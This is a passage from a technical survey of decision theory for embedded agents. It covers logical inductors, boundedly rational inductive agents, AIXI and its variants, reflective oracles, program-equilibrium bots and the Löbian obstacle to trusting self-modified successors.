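Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* tries a more direct method, in which each trader receives a possible action and predicts what would happen if the agent took it. The market therefore produces a separate set of beliefs for every action. The algorithm scores traders only on their predictions for the action the agent took, so a trader can predict well for that action and make arbitrary predictions for the others. Benson-Tilsen writes that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

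With random exploration, the agent sometimes takes the $10 by chance, so the rich trader loses money on its false bets and the agent comes to take the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds. But a predictor may respond differently to an action taken at random than to the same action taken by choice.

In Garrabrant's example, the agent receives the value of the banknote it takes, plus a much larger reward for being predicted to take the $5. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, and its prediction is the market's probability that the agent takes the $5. We can set the larger reward at $100 times that probability and have the agent explore in 1% of rounds by tossing a coin. The predictor cannot tell which rounds those are.

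| The agent's usual choice | Predicted probability of taking the $5 | Taking the $5 pays | Taking the $10 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.995 | $104.50 | $109.50 |
| $10 | 0.005 | $5.50 | $10.50 |

In each row the $10 note pays $5 more, because exploring does not change the prediction. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and gets about $10.50 a round, whereas an agent that usually took the $5 would get about $104.50. The same kind of agent also learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to copy its move, because the opponent does not predict its random defections and so they earn more than cooperating.

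### When the agent can simulate the predictor

The agent in this example treats the prediction as settled because it can look it up. The same thing happens in Gary Drescher's problem Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor is weaker than the agent. The setup is Newcomb's problem, except that the agent can run a complete simulation of the predictor, so it knows whether box 2 is full before it chooses. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both.

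The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it knows how the agent reasons and can follow the argument just given, so it leaves box 2 empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation would remain unsure about box 2 and could treat its choice as evidence about the prediction. It would then take only box 2 and get $1,000,000. This is the clearest case for the view that too much logical knowledge can harm a planner.

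The stronger agent could do as well if it fixed its choice before running the simulation. Updateless decision theory generalises this approach. The agent evaluates its policies using its prior, the probabilities it had before it learned anything, and then keeps to the best policy. Garrabrant's second obstacle is that nobody knows how to do this for facts an agent learns by computing.

In the example, the agent knows whether a hidden bit b is 0 or 1. The predictor doesn't know b and gives each value a probability of 1/2. It is otherwise much more powerful than the agent and can even foresee when the agent will explore, so the first obstacle does not arise. The agent again keeps the note it takes. If b = 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 if it had seen b = 0.

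| Policy | If b = 0 | If b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 if b = 0, and the $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The second policy is far better, but the agent does not follow it. When it sees b = 0, it can no longer get the $100, and it prefers the $10 to the $5. When it sees b = 1, its present choice has no effect on what it would have done with b = 0. So it always takes the $10. Before learning b, the agent would have wanted to commit to the better policy, so it has a reason to replace its own decision theory.

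Garrabrant argues that such cases are common, because people often act as if they might have a secret even when they don't, so that they can keep one when they do. Poker players do this constantly. A Bayesian agent can handle the example by going back to its prior, but a logical inductor has no such prior, because it does not get its later prices by conditioning its first ones on new evidence.

### Choosing by promises and records

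*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use expected utilities for untaken actions. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite set of options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it takes. The theory does not define the rewards that the other options would have given.

Their first motivating example is a choice between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a bet that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which nobody can do. Taking the 0.6 seems rational, and they want a theory that explains why.

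No logically omniscient agent can solve the second example, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in the standard way. Option a₀ is always worth 1/2. Option a₁ is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise.

| What the agent chooses | Value of a₀ | Value of a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 1 |
| a₁ | 1/2 | 0 |

In this problem, no agent can both know the value of each option and always take the more valuable one. If it takes a₀, it knows that a₁ is worth 1, so it should have taken a₁. If it takes a₁, it knows that a₁ is worth 0, so it should have taken a₀.

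The contradiction arises only if the agent knows its own choice while it is comparing the options. Slepnev's agent with the chicken rule avoids it because the agent never proves which action it takes. PA proves that taking a₀ gives a payoff of 1/2 and that taking a₁ gives 0, so the agent takes a₀. But that agent needs a halting oracle and a provable payoff for every action. Oesterheld and colleagues want an agent that learns to make the same choice with limited computing power.

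Besides choosing an option, their agent announces an estimate of the reward it will get. It also considers a list of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within a certain time. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, must satisfy two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
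- It covers every hypothesis on the list. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by taking the recommended option, and the hypothesis's record, which is the total reward in those tests minus the total promised, must sink without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

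A single test can lower the record by at most 1, so the second condition forces the agent to test such a hypothesis infinitely often.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis always recommends a₀ and promises 1/2. The reward matches this promise in every test, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. So from some round on, the agent's estimate is at least 1/2. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 1/2. Taking a₁ always yields 0, so the agent must take a₀ in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Another hypothesis recommends a₁ and promises 1. Each test lowers its record by 1, so the agent may keep rejecting it.

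The promises are essential because average reward alone can make a worse policy look better. Suppose each option is a number and gives a reward equal to that number. One policy takes the largest number on offer, and another takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one. If the agent tries the first policy on {0.2, 0.4} and the second on {0.6, 0.9}, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, so an agent comparing only averages would prefer the worse policy. A hypothesis that promises the largest number and achieves it always earns what it promised, whichever rounds the agent tests it in.

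### An auction that satisfies the conditions

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and receives the resulting reward. Its bid becomes the agent's estimate of that reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) in round n for hypothesis number i. These allowances add up to infinity for each hypothesis, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. But the total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which keeps the average overestimate from staying above zero.

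Suppose the first hypothesis recommends a₀ and promises 1/2, and the second recommends a₁ and promises 1. Once the second has lost its money, it has to save about 1/2 to win again. Its allowance is by then so small that this takes until the round number has grown by a factor of about 7.4. If it goes bankrupt in round 100, it wins again around round 740 and then around round 5,500. The agent never stops testing this hypothesis, but the tests lower the agent's average reward by less and less.

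*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) places this auction in a line of learning systems whose components bid for control, starting with John Holland's "bucket brigade". It describes the main results about logical inductors and BRIAs as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that no trader can systematically beat the market.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. The extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes, but it cannot disappear. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' own time limit, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test it.

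### What a BRIA achieves

If the agent can efficiently identify an option that always yields at least a certain reward when taken, its long-run average reward will be at least that amount. This theorem applies to the Simplified Adversarial Offer, and it implies that nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that can decline to play. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, a BRIA learns to take only box 2. It also solves the 5-and-10 problem, because testing the hypothesis "take the $10 note" yields the predicted reward, and no rich trader can prevent the agent from testing it.

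A second theorem covers options whose payoffs look random to the agent. If such an option has an average payoff of μ, the agent's average reward will be at least μ. For example, the agent might choose in every round between a payoff equal to a new binary digit of π and a sure payoff of 0.6. If it cannot predict the digits, it learns to take the 0.6. If the sure payoff is 0.4 instead, it learns to bet on the digits.

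The last main theorem is about two BRIAs that play a game against each other. In the long run, each gets at least the highest reward that a single move can guarantee, whatever the other player does. Conversely, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, some pair of BRIAs settles arbitrarily close to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, defecting guarantees 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate, although each cares only about the current round. The proof constructs a pair of agents specifically for the chosen pattern of play. When one agent tests a hypothesis like "defect and get 3", the other defects too, so the first gets 1 instead. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it from two BRIAs designed separately.

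Most work on learning to choose among options with unknown rewards aims instead for low regret, the gap between what the agent got and what a better choice would have given it. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard using a version of Newcomb's problem in which the rewards depend on p, the probability that the agent takes a₁. Option a₁ gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and a₂ gives p/4 more than a₁. An agent that always takes a₁ gets 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, because a₂ would have given it 1. If it always takes a₂, it has no regret but gets only 1/4, the lowest expected reward for any p.

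But BRIAs still face Garrabrant's obstacles. Suppose a BRIA usually takes the $10, and the predictor of equal strength cannot tell when the BRIA is testing a hypothesis. A test of "take the $5 and get $105" then yields $5.50, so the hypothesis fails, even though it would be nearly true if the BRIA switched to the $5 permanently. In the hidden-bit problem, "take the $10 when b = 0" yields the promised $10 every time, so the BRIA learns the policy that averages $10.

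### Speed and safety

Neither theory guarantees good performance by any particular date, and for logical inductors no useful general guarantee is possible. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the sentence's price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is still too low after the deadline. This procedure would always finish, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no program can compute those deadlines.

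The algorithm is also far too slow to run, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but resembles practical methods that combine forecasts from many predictors. When they wrote, it was an open empirical question whether a market of simple traders would learn logical patterns well in a limited field. The auction for BRIAs needs less computation, but its guarantees concern averages over infinitely many rounds and allow any number of bad choices at the start.

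Testing raises a more serious problem, because a BRIA must test every hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the BRIA's own estimate, even if the hypothesis recommends something irreversible. In theory, one bad test loses at most 1 unit of reward, which becomes negligible when averaged over many later rounds. But an action that destroys the agent leaves no later rounds, and the criterion doesn't account for this because it counts only the reward in the current round. Random exploration carries the same risk. A designer could leave the dangerous options out of the decision problem, but would need to know in advance which ones they are.

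## Letting agents predict themselves and one another

A BRIA learns which options bring reward without modelling its environment, but an agent that plans several steps ahead needs such a model. If the environment contains other reasoners, the agent has to predict them too, while they may be predicting it. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the standard ideal of an agent that learns a model and plans with it.

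### How AIXI learns and plans

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. An environment ν gives a probability to every sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions, written ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ). AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it mixes all the environments ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. These include every environment that a computer with a source of random bits could simulate. The mixture is

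> ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The weights wᵢ are positive and add up to at most 1. One choice is wᵢ = 1/(i(i+1)), and another gives more weight to environments with shorter programs.

The mixture learns quickly. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and has a weight of 1/20. The mixture then assigns a probability of at least 1/20 to the sequence of percepts that occurs, however long it is. Each time the mixture gives the next percept a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the whole sequence at least halves. Five halvings would take it below 1/20, so the mixture can give the next percept such a low probability at most four times.

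To plan up to a final step m, AIXI chooses the action aₜ that maximises this quantity, in the form that Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give it:

> Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

For every possible history, the calculation finds the best last action, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. The sums average over what the agent might observe.

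AIXI explores without a special rule for doing so. Suppose it has two steps left. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.6. Lever B always gives 1 in half of the mixture and always gives 0 in the other half. Pulling A twice gives a total of 1.2. Pulling B first gives an expected total of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, because the agent can switch to A if B gives 0. So AIXI tries B first, although A has the higher expected reward on the first pull.

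### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's actions enter the formula from outside, and nothing that happens in the environment can alter how AIXI chooses. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating them.

AIXI is also too hard to compute to be part of any environment on its list. Given any computable predictor, another program can run it on the sequence so far and then print whichever bit it rates less likely. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, even though that sequence is computable. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore cannot be computable itself. AIXI's list is somewhat wider than the computable environments, but AIXI is still harder to compute than anything on it. If two AIXI agents meet, each faces an environment to which it gives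 no weight, so the guarantee about learning does not apply.

Game theorists call this difficulty the grain-of-truth problem. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Their result requires each player's prior to give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

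*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how easily a class of strategies can fail to have a grain of truth. Its example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Strategy πₜ cooperates until step t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The class contains these strategies and one that defects only if the opponent does. A player who is sure only that the opponent's strategy is in this class has a best response that is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside it.

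Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state the requirement exactly. For every player, every game under consideration and every choice of strategies for the others from the class, two things must hold:

- The player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the real game.
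- Some strategy that is optimal given those beliefs belongs to the class.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct repair is to treat the agent's actions as part of what it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It applies one universal mixture to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as if a single program had produced both the actions and the percepts. To evaluate an action, it conditions on the history and that action. Other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

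Joint AIXI gives more weight to programs that predicted its past actions well, so its own actions become evidence about the world, as in evidential decision theory. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which can be both a way to procrastinate and a sign of bad air in the room. They require such an agent's model to give every action a positive probability. The universal mixture meets this requirement without a chicken rule because it gives every finite sequence a positive probability.

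Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple world, where each percept is a single bit that copies the action. AIXI learns this at once, but they show that joint AIXI fails to learn it on some sequence of actions. The probability joint AIXI gives to the next percept being a copy drops below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. Its probability for the whole run of copies sinks to 0, whereas in AIXI's mixture that probability never falls below the weight of the copying world. No program can produce such a sequence of actions, so one can think of an adversary as choosing it.

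The universal mixture's predictions can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing, and normalising rescales them to add up to 1. For example, if the mixture gives 0.60 to the copy, 0.01 to the other bit and 0.39 to the sequence ending, normalising raises the probability of the copy to 0.60/0.61, or about 98%. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. In the copying world, then, the missing probability must have gone to sequences that end rather than to the wrong bit. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

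Neither result settles how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions. It might never produce one of the bad sequences, in which case the failure would be harmless. But its actions come from a planning calculation that no program in its mixture can carry out, so nothing guarantees that it learns to predict them. The positive theorem also covers only the percepts that follow the actions actually taken. An agent that predicts these perfectly can still be wrong about what would have followed other actions, and this kind of error led to the failures on Troll Bridge and in the 5-and-10 problem.

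### Reflective oracles

A better repair would give agents and environments the same level of computability, so that each can contain the other. A halting oracle does not achieve this, because it works only for programs that don't consult it.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that can answer questions about its own users. A query is a pair (M, p). M is a program that returns 0 or 1 and may toss coins and consult the oracle, and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. The query asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. An oracle is reflective if it answers every query by these rules:

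- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

The oracle randomises afresh for each call, even if the query is the same. For a program that may run forever, the second rule applies only if M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. This lets the oracle count the probability that M runs forever towards either answer.

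The liar paradox shows why the third rule is needed. Suppose M asks the oracle about (M, 1/2) and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.8, M returns 1 with probability 0.2, so the first two rules require the answer 0 every time. But if the answer is always 0, M always returns 1, and the rules require the answer 1. The oracle is consistent only if it answers 1 half the time. M then returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule allows the oracle to randomise.

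An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which is more than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle on (E, 1/2) and takes the action the oracle returns.

Two such agents can play matching pennies, in which each chooses heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, any pair of choices would lead to a contradiction, because whoever was going to lose would have switched.

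Suppose the agents can use the oracle. Let heads be action 1, and let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second agent choose heads. The first agent wins with probability q if it chooses heads and 1 − q if it chooses tails, so its program E₁ returns 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q. By the same calculation, E₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − p.

Suppose p were 0.7. E₂ would return 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle would answer 0 and the second agent would always choose tails. Then q would be 0, so the first agent would also get the answer 0 and always choose tails. But that would make p equal to 0, not 0.7. Every value of p except 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. At p = q = 1/2, both queries fall exactly on the threshold, and an oracle that answers 1 half the time satisfies all the rules.

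These are also the probabilities that classical game theory recommends. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game like this, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. They use a fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for the prices of a logical inductor.

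The agent can even ask the oracle about its own action without running into the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, which we can scale to utilities of 1 and 0.75. E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the agent takes the $20. It gets u(1) from a separate model of what would happen if its output were 1, and knowing that its output will be 0 does not change that model. The oracle solves the problem of mutual prediction, but the designer still has to supply the model of counterfactuals. Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory for it, so the agent still defects against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

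### How hard reflective oracles are to compute

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can print a series of guesses for each query that converges to the oracle's probability of answering 1, although nobody can tell in general how close the latest guess is.

The program goes through a list of all queries. At stage k it assigns provisional probabilities to the first k queries, in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and checks them by running the programs in those queries for k steps. If the probabilities break the rules, it tries others, and if none work, it goes back a stage. It returns to any given stage only finitely often, so the probabilities converge.

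A reflective oracle therefore cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to calculate how the limit-computable oracle would answer a query about that same program, and then do the opposite. Randomising would not prevent this, because it only protects an oracle from programs that query it without calculating its probabilities. This makes a reflective oracle a weaker assumption than the halting oracle in Slepnev's proof-based agent.

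### Learners that share an oracle

Leike and colleagues use one particular reflective oracle to build a version of AIXI. Its list contains every environment that a program with access to this oracle can produce. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never stop, so the mixture over the list is itself on the list, and an agent with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for it. Environments that contain other such agents are therefore also on the list, which solves the grain-of-truth problem for a class that includes every computable strategy.

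Earlier theorems had suggested that no such class was possible. One of them, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every randomised strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised strategy gives some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class breaks this assumption because it contains a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, and at the step matching its position it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes.

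Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who know which game they are repeating come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. They do this without random exploration, and they need not know that their opponents are Bayesian.

A grain of truth is not enough if the game is unknown. Leike and colleagues describe two players who play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But each player's prior makes it very likely that the player will never get a reward again if it departs from its habit, so neither tries. Both priors give positive probability to the truth, but neither player collects the evidence that would confirm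 it.

Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. If all players do this in any computable game, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1. But Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two such agents may still settle on defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium.

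The most questionable assumption is that every player uses the same oracle. If two players want their coins to match, both choose heads under one reflective oracle and tails under another, so players with different oracles would mispredict each other. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. It is more natural for a single agent that predicts itself.

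### Planning by predicting oneself

AIXI assumes at every step that it will act optimally later, so it must work out the optimal actions for every possible future. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) proposes an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its later actions instead. Like AIXI, it has a mixture ξ over environments. It also has a mixture ζ over policies, which it updates by observing its own actions. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will then behave as ζ predicts. In the paper's experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

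Catt and colleagues prove that the value of Self-AIXI's policy approaches the value of AIXI's, given two assumptions. The first is that ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy, so that it has a grain of truth about itself. The second, which they call "sensible off-policy", is roughly that a single unusual action does not leave the agent much further from optimal play than its usual actions do. Wyeth and colleagues justify the first assumption by letting the agent and its hypotheses share a reflective oracle. They note that nobody has shown the second to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

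*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes a theorem that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. Suppose that in each round an agent can stay outside a room for a reward of 0.3, or go in and choose between pressing a button, which gives a reward of 1, and waiting, which gives nothing. AIXI plans to press the button, so it goes in. Suppose Self-AIXI starts with the prediction that it would press the button only 20% of the time. It values going in at 0.2, so it stays outside. If it went in, it would press the button, since that is the better action. But because it never goes in, it never sees itself press the button and never corrects its prediction.

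*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability ε. The agent in the example would then occasionally enter the room, press the button and correct its prediction. With this change, the agent's long-run performance comes close to optimal without the unproved assumptions. However, random exploration is as risky here as it is for a BRIA.

### Similar agents in one universe

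*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends self-prediction to worlds with several agents. It defines a universe as the agent's own policy together with everything else, including other agents and how they learn. The agent uses a mixture over universes to predict its actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does. The hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle, which gives them the same computational power as the agent, and the paper proves that the agents then have a grain of truth.

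The mixture gives more weight to universes with short descriptions. A universe that contains two copies of one program is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated programs, so the agent starts out expecting some similarity between itself and others. Its own choice is therefore evidence about theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, let s be the probability that the other player makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. Cooperating is worth 2s, and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s. The agent cooperates if s is greater than 3/4.

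The main theorem is that agents with a grain of truth come to play approximately a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. The theorem does not guarantee a stricter equilibrium that uses the true similarities.

The difference can be large. Suppose two identical agents always defect and care only about the current round. Each has learned that defecting gives a reward of 1, and each believes that if it cooperated, the other would do so with probability 0.4. Each therefore expects a reward of only 0.8 from cooperating, so both keep defecting, although mutual cooperation would have given each of them 2. Self-prediction makes cooperation possible for such agents, but whether they cooperate depends on their initial beliefs about actions they never take.

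### Prediction by proof

Agents that can read each other's source code can predict one another without an oracle. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself form such an equilibrium. However, this program defects against every other program, even one that differs from it only by a space.

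DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is less fragile. It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other when their limit k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. If they simulated each other instead, they would never finish. Let p(k) be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. The proof system can verify this implication for every k, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem it proves p(k) for every large enough k. The two copies also form a program equilibrium,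 because a player who switched to a program that defects would face defection and get 1 instead of 2.

Löb's theorem makes the 5-and-10 agent take the wrong note, but here it leads to the better outcome. A reflective oracle doesn't guarantee the better outcome. Suppose two copies of a program each cooperate if the oracle answers that the other cooperates with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle is consistent if it always answers yes, always answers no, or answers yes half the time, so whether the copies cooperate depends on which reflective oracle they have.

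CupodBot swaps the two actions in DupocBot's code. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system. Their system adds to PA a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

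It follows that swapping cooperation and defection in both programs also swaps the actions they take. This swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so they must take opposite actions when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. The same swap turns the proof that two DupocBots cooperate into a proof that two CupodBots defect.

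| Programs | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot (large k) | Both cooperate | 2 and 2 |
| DupocBot and CupodBot (any k) | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | 3 and 0 |
| CupodBot and CupodBot (large k) | Both defect | 1 and 1 |

The program that needs a reason to cooperate does better against both opponents than the one that needs a reason to defect. Lean has checked all these outcomes. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the formal version's roughly 159,000 lines.

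CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot's search fails to prove this. CupodBot cooperates only because its own search finds no proof that DupocBot defects. That search covers finitely many strings, so the proof system can prove that it fails, but the proof may be longer than k symbols. The result of Duclaux and colleagues implies that it is always longer, because a proof of k symbols or fewer would have made DupocBot cooperate.

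## Deciding whether to trust a successor or a changed self

DupocBot has to predict what a program written by someone else will do. An agent that can write programs may have to decide whether to hand over its task to one of them. Suppose a program operates the sluice gates of a reservoir, and its goal G is that the valley below never floods. It could build a successor that forecasts rain better. It could also rewrite part of its own code, which raises the same question. Before doing either, it requires a proof that G will still hold afterwards.

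Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this task in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design tiles if agents with that design approve successors with the same design, so that it repeats like a tile across a floor. They worked in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not" and "for all". *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that they chose it because it has ready-made tools for self-reference, although it suits most real environments poorly.

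### Vingean reflection

To check every gate setting its successor will choose, the parent would have to foresee them all, and then it would already forecast rain as well as the successor does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by the institute's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. An agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would be as smart as they are. Fallenstein and Soares call such reasoning Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. For example, a beginner who bets on a chess champion expects the champion to win but can't predict the moves.

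Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected utility maximisation does not model abstract reasoning about a successor. AIXI, for example, works out all its later decisions in advance. In *Seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski makes a similar complaint about reflective oracles, which make trust easy by letting an agent foresee everything another will do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore use formal proofs, which can cover all of a successor's possible actions at once. They doubt that real agents will act only on proofs, but consider proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

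### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be the parent's formal system, say PA plus a description of the reservoir, and let □φ mean that T proves φ. The successor follows a simple rule: it takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. Write b for "the successor takes action b". To approve the successor, the parent wants to prove b → G for whatever action the successor may choose:

1. b → □(b → G). This follows from the successor's code.
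2. □(b → G) → (b → G). What the successor has proved is true.
3. b → G. This follows from lines 1 and 2.

By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if it already proves b → G. The parent therefore needs its own proof for every action the successor might take, which abstract reasoning was meant to make unnecessary. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the parent running on a faster machine, because the parent cannot prove in general that what it proves is true, even though it acts on its own proofs.

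Logical omniscience does not remove the obstacle. An omniscient parent can calculate what the successor will do on any weather record and check that the action is safe. If there are infinitely many records, it can do this for each one and still not know the general statement that the successor acts safely on every record. Similarly, PA proves of each number that it is not the code of a proof of 2 = 1, but does not prove that no number is.

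*A simple model of the loebstacle* describes an endless series of agents that all use PA. Each agent can quit, explode, or continue, which passes the decision to the next agent. Each agent searches for proofs that an action yields at least a certain utility, starting with the highest utility, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. Ideally, every agent continues. But suppose the next agent starts by searching for a proof that exploding yields high utility. It will find one only if PA is inconsistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the present agent cannot prove that continuing is safe.

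These agents can avoid the problem by searching for proofs in a better order. Suppose each agent first looks for a proof that continuing gives the best result. If there were a proof that all the agents continue, they would all continue, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This works because each agent can predict exactly what the next will do, so it helps little when a successor is smarter than the agent that created it.

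*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a program that accepts successors it can prove safe, fails to prove that it is safe itself, and regains its self-trust after a small change. A designer could also weaken the requirement, so that the parent requires only that a successor act on proofs in T and build only successors that do the same. T can prove this about a copy of the parent from its code. Anyone who believes that T is sound can then conclude that the valley is safe. But the parent now checks only whether its successors will have proofs, not whether G will hold, and it would reject a successor that had moved to a better formal system.

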